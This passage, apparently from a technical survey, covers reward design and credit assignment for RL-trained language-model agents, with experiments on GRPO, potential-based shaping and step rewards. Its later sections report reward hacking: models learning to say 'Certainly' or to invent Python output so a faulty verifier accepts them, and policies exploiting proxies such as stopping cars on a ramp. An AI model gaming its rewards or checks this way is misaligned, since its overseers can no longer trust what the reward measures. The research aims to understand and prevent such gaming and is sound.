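Suppose the agent, training with outcome-only GRPO, attempts a cancellation four times. In three rollouts it looks up the booking, and two of these succeed. In the fourth it skips the lookup, guesses the reservation number and fails. Each success gets an advantage of +0.87 and each failure gets −0.87, so the three lookups average +0.29 while skipping the lookup gets −0.87. Training therefore pushes the agent back towards looking up bookings, even though the lookup itself earns no reward.

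This correction works only if some rollouts succeed and every turn gets the rollout's advantage. If the training code gave the whole advantage to the cancellation turn, the agent would learn which cancellations to avoid but would get no direct signal about the lookup. The same network produces every turn, so updates aimed at cancellations could also change how often the agent looks things up, and the lookup turn would get no credit to counteract that change.

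Modecrua and colleagues' discounted returns avoid this problem by passing some of the cancellation's reward back to the lookup.

Giving every turn the same credit, however, makes training noisier. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) calls a situation routine if the distribution of final rewards is the same whatever the policy does there. For example, a programming agent that has decided to inspect a failing test can rerun the test or read a saved log, with much the same result. In a routine situation, the advantage is unrelated to the agent's choice, so uniform credit reinforces each option about as often as it suppresses it. These effects cancel on average but not within a single batch, so routine turns add noise without adding any signal.

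Pernot and Retault compare uniform credit with an ideal method that knows the value of every action. If $\rho$ is the share of turns that matter, the ideal method's signal-to-noise ratio is higher than uniform credit's by a factor proportional to $1/\sqrt{\rho}$. Reducing the share from 1 in 4 to 1 in 100 would make that factor five times as large. The formula fitted their simulated environment almost perfectly. However, a real method has to estimate the value of each action, and large errors in the estimates remove much of the benefit.

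Whether a lookup is routine also depends on the policy. If the agent almost never skips it, only minor choices remain, such as how to word the call. Once the agent starts skipping it, the choice of whether to do the lookup matters again.

### Four ways of assigning credit

Pernot and Retault's result suggests that credit should go to the turns that matter. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, tested a simple version of this idea on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, where an agent might exchange an item in a customer's order. This version did worse than giving every turn the same credit.

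In each run, the untrained model Qwen3-14B made six attempts at each of eight tasks. The researchers then trained several copies of the model on these 48 rollouts, changing only the reward or the way they assigned credit, so differences in the data could not explain differences in the results. They limited training to one round because the copies would then behave differently and produce different rollouts.

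They compared four methods:

- **Binary.** The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, as in ordinary outcome-only training.
- **Uniform.** The reward is a graded score for how much of the database the agent changed correctly, and every turn gets the rollout's full advantage.
- **Progress turns.** The reward is the same graded score, but the advantage goes only to turns that improved the database, in proportion to the improvement.
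- **Random turns.** The method takes the credit from the progress turns and moves it to randomly chosen turns.

Suppose a six-turn rollout has an advantage of +1.2, and its only database change is an exchange on the last turn. The uniform method gives +1.2 to all six turns. The progress method gives +1.2 to the exchange turn and 0 to the other five, and the random method gives +1.2 to one turn chosen at random.

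This example is typical, because lookups don't change the database. In 98% of the rollouts, all the measured progress fell on a single turn, but success required a chain of five to eight tool calls, most of them lookups. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that these lookups were necessary by tracing the source of the final call's arguments. In every successful rollout, the order, item and product numbers came from earlier lookups. In a sample of 16 successes, 95% of the identifiers appeared nowhere in the customer's instructions. A designer can use the same tracing to find necessary steps that a correlation would miss.

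The researchers tested the models on new tasks and measured the share of required database fields that each model set correctly. They also measured full task success:

| Training | Turns that get credit | Required fields correct | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 52.2% | 36.7% |
| Binary | All | 48.4% | 35.1% |
| Uniform | All | 56.3% | 40.3% |
| Progress turns | Usually one | 51.0% | 34.0% |
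| Random turns | Usually one | 51.3% | not reported |

(The random-turn score averages four runs and the others average five.)

The graded reward beat the binary one by 7.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 14.9). The grading didn't need to be precise. A version with only three levels scored 56.0%, probably because even coarse grades can differ between attempts that all fail.

The evidence on where to assign credit is weaker. The uniform method beat the progress method in all five runs, but the margin ranged from 0.3 to 13.4 points. The average gap of 5.3 points is about 2.2 standard errors, short of the 2.8 needed for significance at the usual 5% level with five runs. The gap in full success, 6.3 points, just reaches that level. The binary reward appeared to do harm, leaving the model 3.8 points below the untrained one, but that difference is also about 2.2 standard errors.

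The test was noisy. When Zhou and colleagues retested four of the uniform models, the scores changed by −4 to +16 points, so the main comparisons are always between models tested in the same batch.

### The shuffled control

The random-turn method controls for the number of turns credited. The progress method credits far fewer turns than the uniform method. If the researchers had compared only those two, they might have made the common mistake of concluding that the progress method had picked the wrong turns and that a better way of picking them would fix the problem. The random method credits as few turns as the progress method but uses no information about progress, so comparing the two would show whether the choice of turns matters.

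On the retail tasks, neither method was clearly better. In the four runs that included both, the random method scored 1.4 points higher, with a confidence interval from −7 to +10. The interval is wide enough that choosing the right turns could still have a real benefit.

Results were more precise on a second benchmark, BFCL V3, which consists of multi-turn tool-calling tasks. Its checker inspects the state of the system after every user request, so it detects progress on about two of the five or six necessary calls. In eight runs with Qwen3-8B, crediting only the calls where it detected progress lowered success by 3.6 points compared with crediting every turn. Giving the same credit to random turns instead lowered it by 3.4 points. The confidence interval for the difference between these two effects was within about 3 points of zero.

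The researchers then repeated the main comparison with ToolACE-2-8B, a tool-calling model from the Llama family. Over 32 runs, crediting only the turns where the checker detected progress lowered success by 4.8 points, with a confidence interval of 3.3 to 6.3. This is the strongest evidence that narrow credit does harm. (All the runs used the same 20 test tasks, so the interval doesn't cover how much the effect might vary on other tasks.)

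One difference between the methods remained. Giving all six turns the full advantage hands out six times as much credit in total as giving it to one turn. The retail experiment limited the size of each update, which reduces this problem. In a further 20 runs with ToolACE-2-8B, Zhou and colleagues held the total credit fixed and varied only the number of turns that shared it:

| Turns that share the credit | Change in success compared with all turns |
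|---|---|
| One turn, with the most visible progress | −4.8 points |
| About three turns with visible progress | −1.7 points |
| About three random turns | −0.3 points |
| Every tool call (five or six) | +1.0 points |

Crediting a single turn clearly hurts, but it is less certain that crediting more than three helps. Crediting every tool call beat crediting the three progress turns by a statistically significant 2.7 points, but crediting three random turns did almost as well as crediting all turns. Giving every turn the full advantage added another 3.3 points, so the total amount of credit also mattered.

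Zhou and colleagues attribute the harm to narrow credit leaving most of the necessary steps without reinforcement. This explanation fits the progress method well because that method never credits lookups. It fits the random method less well because every turn is equally likely to get the credit, so each turn's average credit is the same as if the total were divided evenly. With enough rollouts, lookups would get their full share, but in a single batch of 48 the credit is much noisier than an even split. The two narrow methods may therefore have scored about the same for different reasons.

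The researchers argue that noise can't be the whole explanation, because narrow credit performed better in a small artificial environment whenever it covered the entire chain. In a version where each step depended on the previous ones, narrow credit performed better once the verifier could check about 80% of the necessary steps. The verifier can check roughly 15% of them in the retail tasks and 40% in BFCL V3. The researchers didn't reproduce this crossover with a real model, even when they supplied the correct labels for lookups.

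### What this means for calibrated rewards

The coverage study did not test rewards based on correlations. Its progress method divides up an existing advantage, whereas Iterative Reward Calibration gives each type of turn its own reward. The study's results are therefore most relevant to designers who use correlations to decide which turns get any credit. If only exact matches passed the threshold and training ignored every other turn, credit could go to as few turns as in the progress method.

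Crediting earlier turns for later rewards should avoid most of the harm. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, each turn got credit in proportion to the progress still to come, so the lookups before a write shared its credit. Over five runs with Qwen3-8B, this method scored 2.5 points higher than dividing the same total evenly among all turns (confidence interval −1.9 to +6.9), and 4.5 points higher than crediting only the progress turns. Modecrua and colleagues' discounted returns work similarly but give the earliest lookups less credit.

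The retail agent also varied in whether it completed the necessary chain, doing so in only about 70% of rollouts. If 37% of rollouts succeeded, all of them with a complete chain, then completing the chain would have a phi of about 0.5 with success. A component that rewards making every required lookup could easily pass an audit, while one that rewards making any lookup would probably fail because almost every rollout contains a lookup. Before rejecting a necessary step as a component, a designer should check whether a more specific version of it varies.

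The study's main experiments cover only one round of training, so they can't show whether the lookups would deteriorate over hundreds of steps or whether the outcome reward would restore them. The findings also apply only to verifiers that check a system's state and to models that can already do some of the tasks. The researchers found no difference between the methods with Qwen3-4B, which completed the chain in only 24% of rollouts.

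More informative rewards for individual turns can still help. *TRACE* (2026) adds a reward for how much each turn raises the probability that a reference model assigns to the correct answer. Unlike a database check, this can reward a turn that only gathers information. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, adding it raised Qwen3-4B's score from 30.0 with the outcome reward alone to 34.6. The comparison has no shuffled control, so it can't show how much of the gain came from rewarding the right turns.

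### Potential-based shaping

Some rewards have the same total in every rollout of a task and still speed up learning. The classic example is the potential-based shaping mentioned earlier. Ng, Harada and Russell developed it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) to guide an agent without changing which policy is best.

Rewards for progress often change which policy is best. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give the example of a cyclist who loses 1 point per step and gets 100 for reaching a goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back costs 1. The cyclist can then go back and forth forever, gaining a point per round trip. In a 1998 experiment with a similar reward, a simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point.

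Ng and colleagues' solution is to reward the change in the potential $\Phi$ at each step. Moving forward then earns 3 points and moving back loses 3, so a round trip gains nothing. Without discounting, the intermediate potentials cancel over a rollout from state $s_0$ to state $s_T$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, all attempts at the same task get the same total shaping reward, so that total can't predict success within a task.

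For the airline agent, the potential could be an estimate of the chance of success. Suppose it is 0.4 at the start and 0.6 after the lookup. Cancelling the right booking raises it to 0.9, while cancelling the wrong one lowers it to 0.1:

| Step | Right booking cancelled | Wrong booking cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Cancellation | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| End of conversation | −0.9 | −0.1 |
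| **Total** | **−0.4** | **−0.4** |

The totals are equal, but the wrong cancellation gets a penalty as soon as it happens. An algorithm that learns from the reward at each step, such as PPO, can use this penalty before it has learned to predict the final outcome. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that, for several standard algorithms, shaping has the same effect as using the potential as the initial estimate of each state's value. Ordinary GRPO compares only the totals, so this kind of shaping would not affect it.

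Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured the effect on learning speed in a grid world. The agent has to find the only gap in a line of lava, and stepping into the lava ends the attempt. It trained with PPO, and each average covers ten runs:

| Added reward | Success rate, averaged over training |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| Potential based on straight-line distance | 45% |
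| Potential based on the shortest safe path | 84% |
| Bonus for getting closer, with no penalty for moving away | 0% |

The shortest-path potential helped because it led the agent to the gap, while the straight-line potential often led it towards the lava. The 28-point gain is only just statistically significant, but it rose to 35 points when the researchers repeated the test with an agent that could see less of the grid. The one-sided bonus made the agent move in loops, like the cyclist. With discounting, each potential gives the same total to an attempt that ends in the lava as to one that reaches the goal, so comparing totals would not have shown that the shortest-path potential was much more useful.

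Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged can still interfere with learning. In an easier grid with a wall instead of lava, the agent with the smaller field of view averaged 94% success without shaping and 65% with the shortest-path potential. The shaped average was lower because three of the ten shaped runs never learned the task.

An audit of shaping rewards can also produce meaningless correlations. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the total shaping reward equals the starting distance. Distant goals are usually harder to reach, so across many tasks the total will correlate negatively with success even though it is constant within each task.

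Discounting causes a similar problem, because the potentials then cancel only if the designer discounts each step's reward before adding it to the total. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's failed runs, the undiscounted total was 2.5 to 2.8 points for attempts that ran out of time and 2.1 for attempts that reached the goal. A designer who correlated these undiscounted totals with success might conclude that the shaping was harmful and reverse its sign.

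If the properly discounted total still varies between attempts at the same task, some attempts probably ended in a state with non-zero potential. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that this can happen when training cuts attempts short, and that shaping can then change which policy is best.

A designer can test whether the potential partway through a rollout predicts the outcome, instead of auditing the total. In the airline example, the potential after the cancellation is 0.9 in the successful rollout and 0.1 in the failed one. This test can identify an uninformative potential, but finding out whether a potential speeds up learning requires a training run.

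Group normalisation can make a reward dangerous even when its total is tightly limited. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models on household tasks in a text-based simulator and rewarded them for getting better at predicting what they would see next. These rewards could change a rollout's total by at most 0.1, while success was worth 10. But with the usual division by the standard deviation, the models learned to predict almost perfectly and stopped completing tasks. The division magnified the small prediction reward, as it did in the earlier airline group where every attempt failed, and cutting the prediction reward's weight tenfold made no difference.

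Ng and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this reward, because the reward's potential depends on the model's own predictions. Without the division, a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 51.6% of tasks with the prediction reward and 52.6% without that reward.

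## A step-by-step mathematics reward that passed its test before training

A correlation with success can't show whether a reward gives credit to the right steps within a rollout. A more direct check is to compute how the reward would change the policy's parameters and compare that with the change that would raise accuracy fastest. Singh and colleagues ran this check on a reward for individual steps in mathematics solutions, and the two changes pointed in nearly the same direction. But the reward did not beat outcome-only GRPO once they accounted for the computation it used, and at a high weight it left the model worse than before training.

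### How the reward scores a step

The training code cuts each solution at five fixed positions, which gives six segments. From each cut, the model writes four new endings (continuations), and the share that reach the right answer is the estimated chance of success at that point. A segment's credit is the change in this estimate from its start to its end. Suppose the model makes a sign error in the fourth segment:

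| Segment | Correct continuations from its end | Estimated chance | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2. Sets up the right equation | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 3. Simplifies it | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4. Drops a minus sign | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 5. Solves the wrong equation | 0 of 4 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 6. Gives a wrong answer | (solution complete) | 0 | 0 |

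The estimate starts at a fixed 0.5 and ends at 1 or 0, depending on the verifier's verdict. The code adds each segment's credit to the solution's ordinary GRPO advantage, so training suppresses the sign error more strongly than the correct setup.

The idea follows *VinePPO*, by Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), which uses a language model's ability to restart from any point in a text. They found that most steps hardly change the chance of success. Their method outperformed competing methods on two sets of mathematics problems, in as little as a third of the training time.

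Checking whether the total reward correlates with success would be useless here, because the correlation is perfect even if the intermediate estimates are random numbers. As in potential-based shaping, these estimates cancel when the six credits are added, so the total always equals the final outcome minus 0.5. That is +0.5 for every correct solution and −0.5 for every wrong one.

### Testing the direction of the update

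The *gradient* of accuracy is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises its expected accuracy fastest. Training on a batch of solutions also moves the parameters in some direction, which is approximately

$$u = \sum_g \sum_h c_{g,h}\, \nabla \log \pi(a_{g,h})$$

Here $a_{g,h}$ is token $h$ of solution $g$ (a token is a word or part of one), $\pi(a_{g,h})$ is the probability the policy assigns to that token, and $c_{g,h}$ is the token's credit. The test measures the cosine of the angle between this update and the gradient of accuracy. A cosine of 1 means they point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite.

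Singh and colleagues first remove the part of each direction that a reward for whole solutions could produce. In a two-step solution, outcome-only training must reinforce or suppress both steps together, while a step reward can give +1 to the first and −1 to the second. The test examines this difference, so it can detect a useful reward whose total is the same in every rollout.

In four tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the cosines were 0.97, 0.66, 0.89 and 0.82, averaging 0.84. The cosines for two control rewards averaged about zero. One control was the same reward with its credits shuffled within each solution, similar to the control for tool-using agents in the previous section. The other was an implicit reward, which compares how likely the current model and the original model are to write each token.

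The controls show that a high cosine is not automatic, but 0.84 probably overstates how well the reward matches the true gradient. Nobody can compute that gradient exactly, so the researchers estimated it from continuations too. They used separate samples for the reward and the reference estimate, but they divided solutions the same way and used the same verifier for both, so an error in the division or the verifier could affect both the reward and the reference.

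### A good direction with too much weight

Singh and colleagues then trained the model for 32 updates on problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. They rescaled the step credits, multiplied them by a weight, and added them to the outcome advantage. Outcome-only training raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. The step reward gave these results in comparison:

| Weight of the step reward | Training runs | Accuracy compared with outcome-only |
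|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14 | −0.5 points |
| 0.5 | 14 | −0.4 points |
| 1 | 14 | −0.3 points |
| 2 | 6 | −6.5 points |
| 3 | 6 | −6.4 points |
| 4 | 6 | −10.5 points |
| 5 | 8 | −12.4 points |

At the three lowest weights, results were statistically equivalent to those of outcome-only training within a margin of 3 points, so a small benefit or harm remains possible. At a weight of 5, the model scored 7.1 points lower after training than before.

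In two runs with a weight of 5, the researchers repeated the test every four updates. The reward kept pointing in the right direction, with a cosine between 0.969 and 1, but accuracy in one of the runs fell from 25% to 12%. By KL divergence, the policy had also moved about 30 times as far from its starting behaviour as with a low weight, which is consistent with over-optimising the reward.

Neither a cosine nor a correlation can reveal this danger, because neither depends on the size of the reward. Multiplying the step reward by ten leaves both unchanged. A designer who sets each reward to $\alpha$ times its correlation, as in Iterative Reward Calibration, still has to find a safe value of $\alpha$ by training.

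The shuffled reward did less damage than the real one. With a weight of 4 and the same rescaling, training with the real reward ended 7.4 points lower than training with the shuffled copy over five runs. One possible reason is that accurately placed credits reinforce each other and move the policy further, while shuffled ones partly cancel. The researchers matched the size of the credits but not of the resulting updates, so they couldn't test this explanation.

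The rescaling method also mattered. The main method divides the credits by the largest credit in the batch, but the runs with a weight of 5 standardised the credits and the outcome advantages separately. With a weight of 3, the loss was 6.4 points under the first method and 14.0 under the second. A weight that is safe in one training setup may therefore be unsafe in another.

A few short training runs at different weights are a better guide. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a study of small mathematics models, takes this approach by comparing mixtures in which the step reward makes up 10%, 50% and 90% of the total.

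Singh and colleagues found little evidence that the reward helped other models. In 43 runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, none of nine reward weights beat the outcome-only average. Two runs of another model, Phi-4, improved on outcome-only training by 8 and 9 points, but they used different weights, with only one run at each.

They also tried the reward on problems so hard that 89% of groups had the same outcome in every attempt, almost always failure. The step reward finished 4.3 points lower on average across three runs, even though dense rewards should help most on such problems. As in the star-graph puzzle, the model succeeded so rarely that there was little progress to measure.

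### What the continuations cost

These comparisons gave each method the same number of updates, which ignores the cost of generating the continuations. With evenly spaced cuts, the text remaining after the five cuts adds up to 5/6 + 4/6 + 3/6 + 2/6 + 1/6 = 2.5 full-length solutions. With $k$ continuations per cut, their share of all generated tokens is therefore about

$$\frac{2.5k}{1 + 2.5k}$$

For four continuations this is 91%, exactly the share that Singh and colleagues measured.

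A separate set of experiments used a fixed budget of 12.25 million generated tokens and a learning rate one-tenth that of the earlier experiments. They measured accuracy on sampled answers, whereas the earlier experiments had the model always choose its most likely next token. The results therefore can't be combined with those in the table of weights.

In the first five runs, the step reward led outcome-only GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates. But it used up its tokens after 50 updates, while outcome-only training made 584 and finished 14.3 points ahead. Twelve new runs gave similar results and also tested fewer continuations:

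| | 1 continuation per cut | 2 per cut | 4 per cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens spent on continuations | 70% | 83% | 91% |
| Updates within the budget | 163 | 92 | 50 |
| Difference at equal updates | +1.4 points | +1.8 points | +1.0 points |
| Difference at equal tokens | −6.8 points | −11.2 points | −14.9 points |
| Difference at equal training time | −2.2 points | −5.1 points | −7.8 points |

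The gap is smaller at equal training time because the model only generates the continuations and doesn't train on them, and generating text in large batches takes less compute than training on it. The run with four continuations took about 8 minutes, compared with 26 for outcome-only training.

Those time comparisons stop when training with the step reward uses up its token budget. In a further study with longer solutions, Singh and colleagues let step-reward training continue for as long as outcome-only training took to use its budget. Four continuations still trailed outcome-only training by 3.3 points. One continuation trailed by 1.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 behind to 0.5 ahead, so it may have been about as good.

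The length limit had widened the original gap. At 380 tokens, 73% of the untrained model's solutions hit the limit, so the model spent part of training learning to finish in time, and the method with more updates had more chances to learn this. At 768 tokens, only 20% hit the limit, and the four-continuation reward trailed by 6.6 points at equal tokens.

These results don't refute the method of Kazemnejad and colleagues, who used nine continuations at every reasoning step, models already fine-tuned on the task, and several updates per batch. Singh and colleagues' closest adaptation used four continuations at fixed positions and scored 1.1 points lower than outcome-only training given the same amount of time. All the fixed-budget experiments used models of at most 4 billion parameters and mathematics problems with numerical answers, and a typical run lasted less than an hour. Larger models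 or longer training could give different results.

Most rule-based components would avoid this overhead. Checking whether an airline agent cancelled the right booking is simple and requires no extra text from the model, so comparing rewards at equal numbers of updates would be nearly fair. A reward based on gradients can also add fairly little overhead. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) describes one that scores correct solutions by how closely their gradients match an expert solution's. It adds 8.3% overhead to outcome-only GRPO, partly because it computes gradients only for the model's last layer.

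Using less compute doesn't guarantee a benefit, however. Singh and colleagues replaced the continuations with a learned critic that predicts success from the model's internal state. One version credits each segment with the change in predicted success, and the other subtracts the prediction from the final reward. With the same number of tokens, the first finished 0.4 points behind outcome-only training and the second finished 0.7 points ahead. The critic increased training time by almost a quarter, and with equal training time, both versions were behind.

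### Predicting the size of the gain

The cosine leaves out the noise in an update as well as its cost. A second test, called gradient efficiency, includes both. If $h$ is the gradient of accuracy, a step of size $\eta$ along the update $u$ raises accuracy by roughly

$$\eta \langle u, h\rangle - \frac{L}{2}\eta^2 \lVert u\rVert^2$$

where $\langle u, h\rangle$ is larger when the two directions agree and $L$ measures how quickly the gradient changes. The best step size gives a gain of $\langle u,h\rangle^2 / (2L\lVert u\rVert^2)$. Averaging over many batches, Singh and colleagues define efficiency as

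$$\frac{(E\langle u, \hat h\rangle)^2}{E\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

where $\hat h$ is the estimated gradient. Dividing by the tokens used per update gives efficiency per token.

With four continuations, the step reward was 1.56 times as efficient as outcome-only GRPO per update but only 0.145 times as efficient per token. To turn such figures into predictions, the researchers assumed that a reward with 0.45 times the efficiency per token would end at the accuracy that outcome-only training reaches after 45% of the budget:

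| Continuations per cut | Efficiency per token | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 35.9% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 31.9% | 29.9% |
| 4 | 0.15 | 27.5% | 26.3% |

(Outcome-only training reached 41.2%.)

The predictions are in the right order, but this only weakly supports the test. The three rewards were almost equally efficient per update, at 1.55 to 1.63, so their order per token mostly reflects how many tokens they used, and a designer could have predicted that order by counting tokens.

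The test ranked the two learned critics in the wrong order. The version that credits changes in predicted success had the higher efficiency per token, 1.36 against 1.15, but finished 1.1 points behind the other. Their predicted average leads over outcome-only training for most of the run were 2.0 and 0.9 points, but the actual leads were 0.2 and 0.0.

Averaged over training, the predictions were 0.8 to 1.8 points too high for all five rewards. The test describes a single ideal step from the untrained model, whereas real training takes many steps at a fixed learning rate while the policy changes. An error of one or two points matters little when a reward is 15 points behind, but it is as large as the gains a designer might hope to find.

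Even if a gain of this size is real, a simpler method may produce a similar one. On the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, Singh and colleagues gained 0.8 points with the same number of tokens by choosing problems whose predicted chance of success was close to 50%. Outcome-only training came within half a point of that result when they doubled the initial learning rate and gradually reduced it. A new reward should therefore be compared with a well-tuned baseline.

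### A verifier that accepted unboxed answers

Both tests also depend on the verifier. MATH solutions conventionally put the final answer in a box. Singh and colleagues' default verifier used the boxed answer, or the last number in the solution if there was no box. Boxing an answer therefore earned no extra reward, and some models gradually stopped boxing their answers.

One 4-billion-parameter model finished with 81.4% accuracy under this verifier but 0.4% under a strict one that required a boxed answer. It may still have been good at mathematics, but it had stopped giving answers in the required form, and the training reward couldn't reflect the change. The researchers flagged an evaluation whenever the two accuracies differed by more than 10 points. Outcome-only models trained at twice the usual learning rate did worst, with 49 of 408 evaluations flagged.

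This problem didn't cause the step reward's poor results, since it appeared in neither step-reward nor outcome-only training in the twelve-run comparison. Retraining affected setups with the strict verifier eliminated the problem without reducing accuracy. Scoring a sample of rollouts with both verifiers during training can catch it with little extra work.

Accepting wrong answers can do more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to a verifier for arithmetic problems. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to use the word and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code and make up the code's output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Random errors and rejecting correct answers mostly just slowed training.

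The initial error rate did not predict which of these would happen. A verifier that rarely makes mistakes on the untrained model's answers can still cause a collapse if the model learns to trigger those mistakes. Verifiers can also get worse as the answers change. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites a verifier that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. A designer who repeats an audit during training should therefore check a new sample of success labels by hand before recalculating correlations.

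## Rewards that tracked the goal until they were optimised

In a simulation of cars merging onto a highway, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two go together among human drivers. But when researchers trained a policy to control a few of the cars and rewarded it for average speed, it stopped its cars on the on-ramp. Highway traffic no longer had to slow down for merging cars, so average speed rose, but the people on the ramp had extremely long commutes.

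This reward would have passed an audit of human driving, where it correlated with success because human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely. Any reward component can fail in this way if its correlation with success was measured on an earlier policy.

### Hacking despite a positive correlation

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this example and eight other flawed *proxy rewards*, measurable rewards that stand in for what the designer wants. They used simulators of traffic, a COVID outbreak and blood glucose control, plus an Atari game. They trained policies on each proxy and scored them with the true reward. Five of the nine proxies led to policies with low true reward.

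More capable policies often did more harm. In the traffic simulator, small networks learned to merge by slightly slowing the other cars, while larger ones stopped on the ramp. The behaviour changed abruptly as the networks grew, and three other proxies produced similar changes. An audit that uses rollouts from a small model may therefore be a poor guide to how a larger one behaves.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether low correlations could explain the hacking. They took one policy from the first 1% of training and another from the point where proxy reward was highest, and correlated proxy and true reward over 30 rollouts of each. Only the speed proxy correlated negatively with the true reward. The other proxies correlated positively, including some that led to hacking, and their correlations stayed fairly high in the trained policies.

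This is possible because a correlation only compares rollouts from the same policy, so it could stay the same while training made every rollout worse. The correlations were still somewhat informative, since the most strongly correlated proxies produced no hacking and the negatively correlated one produced the most.

### A definition based on the old policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this pattern to define reward hacking. The definition starts from a base policy, such as human driving. A proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a correlation of $r > 0$ with the true reward over the situations the base policy encounters and the actions it takes. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

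The first condition rules out rewards that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The second sets a threshold, so a policy that improves only a little does not count as reward hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five settings. The proxy correlated positively with the true reward under the base policy every time, and optimising it made the true reward worse every time:

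| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | True reward, base policy | True reward, after optimising the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic | Ignores the political cost of restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Glucose (thousands) | Puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health | −72.6 | −599.0 |
| Language model | Uses a small reward model instead of a larger one | 16.37 | 9.16 |
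| Tomato gridworld | Pays a robot for standing where all the plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 |

(Each score is the median of five training runs.)

Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation between speed and short commutes under simulated human driving, whereas Pan and colleagues had found a negative one in their own agents' rollouts. The different driving data most likely explain the disagreement, though the calculations may also have differed in other ways.

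### A rare behaviour in a good correlation

A small invented example shows how a proxy can look good and still reward the wrong thing. Suppose a car on the ramp can do one of three things:

| Behaviour | Share among human drivers | Average speed | Average commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges smoothly | 49.5% | 60 km/h | 10 minutes |
| Merges clumsily | 49.5% | 50 km/h | 12 minutes |
| Stops on the ramp | 1% | 65 km/h | 20 minutes |

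The correlation between speed and short commutes is 0.60, high enough to pass most audits. But a policy that maximises speed will always stop on the ramp, which will raise the average commute from 11.1 to 20 minutes.

The proxy looks better in the audit when the harmful behaviour is rarer. A sample of 100 independent merges has a 37% chance of containing no stopped car. Only two behaviours would then remain, and the measured correlation would be 1.

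### How much change a correlation can support

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves when a policy changes. It uses three quantities:

- $r$ is the correlation under the old policy.
- $g$ is the increase in the average proxy reward, in standard deviations of the proxy under the old policy.
- $\chi^2$ (chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the old policy's.

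$\chi^2$ is the sum, over all behaviours, of the squared change in each behaviour's share divided by its old share. A large increase in a rare behaviour therefore counts heavily. For a policy that always stops on the ramp, the stopping term is 0.99² / 0.01 ≈ 98, out of a total of 99.

If $t$ is the improvement in true reward, in standard deviations of the true reward under the old policy, the bound is

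$$t \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The proof is short. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the old policy, and call them $\tilde Z$ for the proxy and $Z$ for the true reward. The combination $\tilde Z - rZ$ then has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can shift the mean of any quantity by at most its old standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Under the new policy the combination has mean $g - rt$, so

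$$g - rt \le \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

and solving for $t$ gives the bound.

The bound guarantees an improvement only when its right-hand side is positive, which requires

$$\sqrt{\chi^2} < \frac{g}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

For $r$ = 0.5, the limit is $g/\sqrt{0.75}$, or 1.15$g$. For $r$ = 0.9, it is $g/\sqrt{0.19}$, or 2.29$g$.

Raising the proxy requires some change in behaviour, and applying the same inequality to the proxy alone shows that $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ must be at least $g$. With a correlation of 0.5, the guarantee therefore covers only policies whose $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is between $g$ and the limit of 1.15$g$, which means that almost all of the change in behaviour has to go into raising the proxy.

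The correlation $r$ is the cosine of the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and $g/\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is the cosine of the angle between the proxy and the change in behaviour. The true reward is certain to rise if the two angles add up to less than 90°. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°, so the guarantee holds if the change in behaviour is within 30° of the proxy. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to 26°, so the change can be anywhere within 64°.

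In the ramp example, where the correlation is 0.60, the limit is 1.25$g$:

| New policy | $g$ | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Limit on $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Average commute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always merges smoothly | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 10 minutes |
| Always stops on the ramp | 1.95 | 9.95 | 2.43 | 20 minutes |

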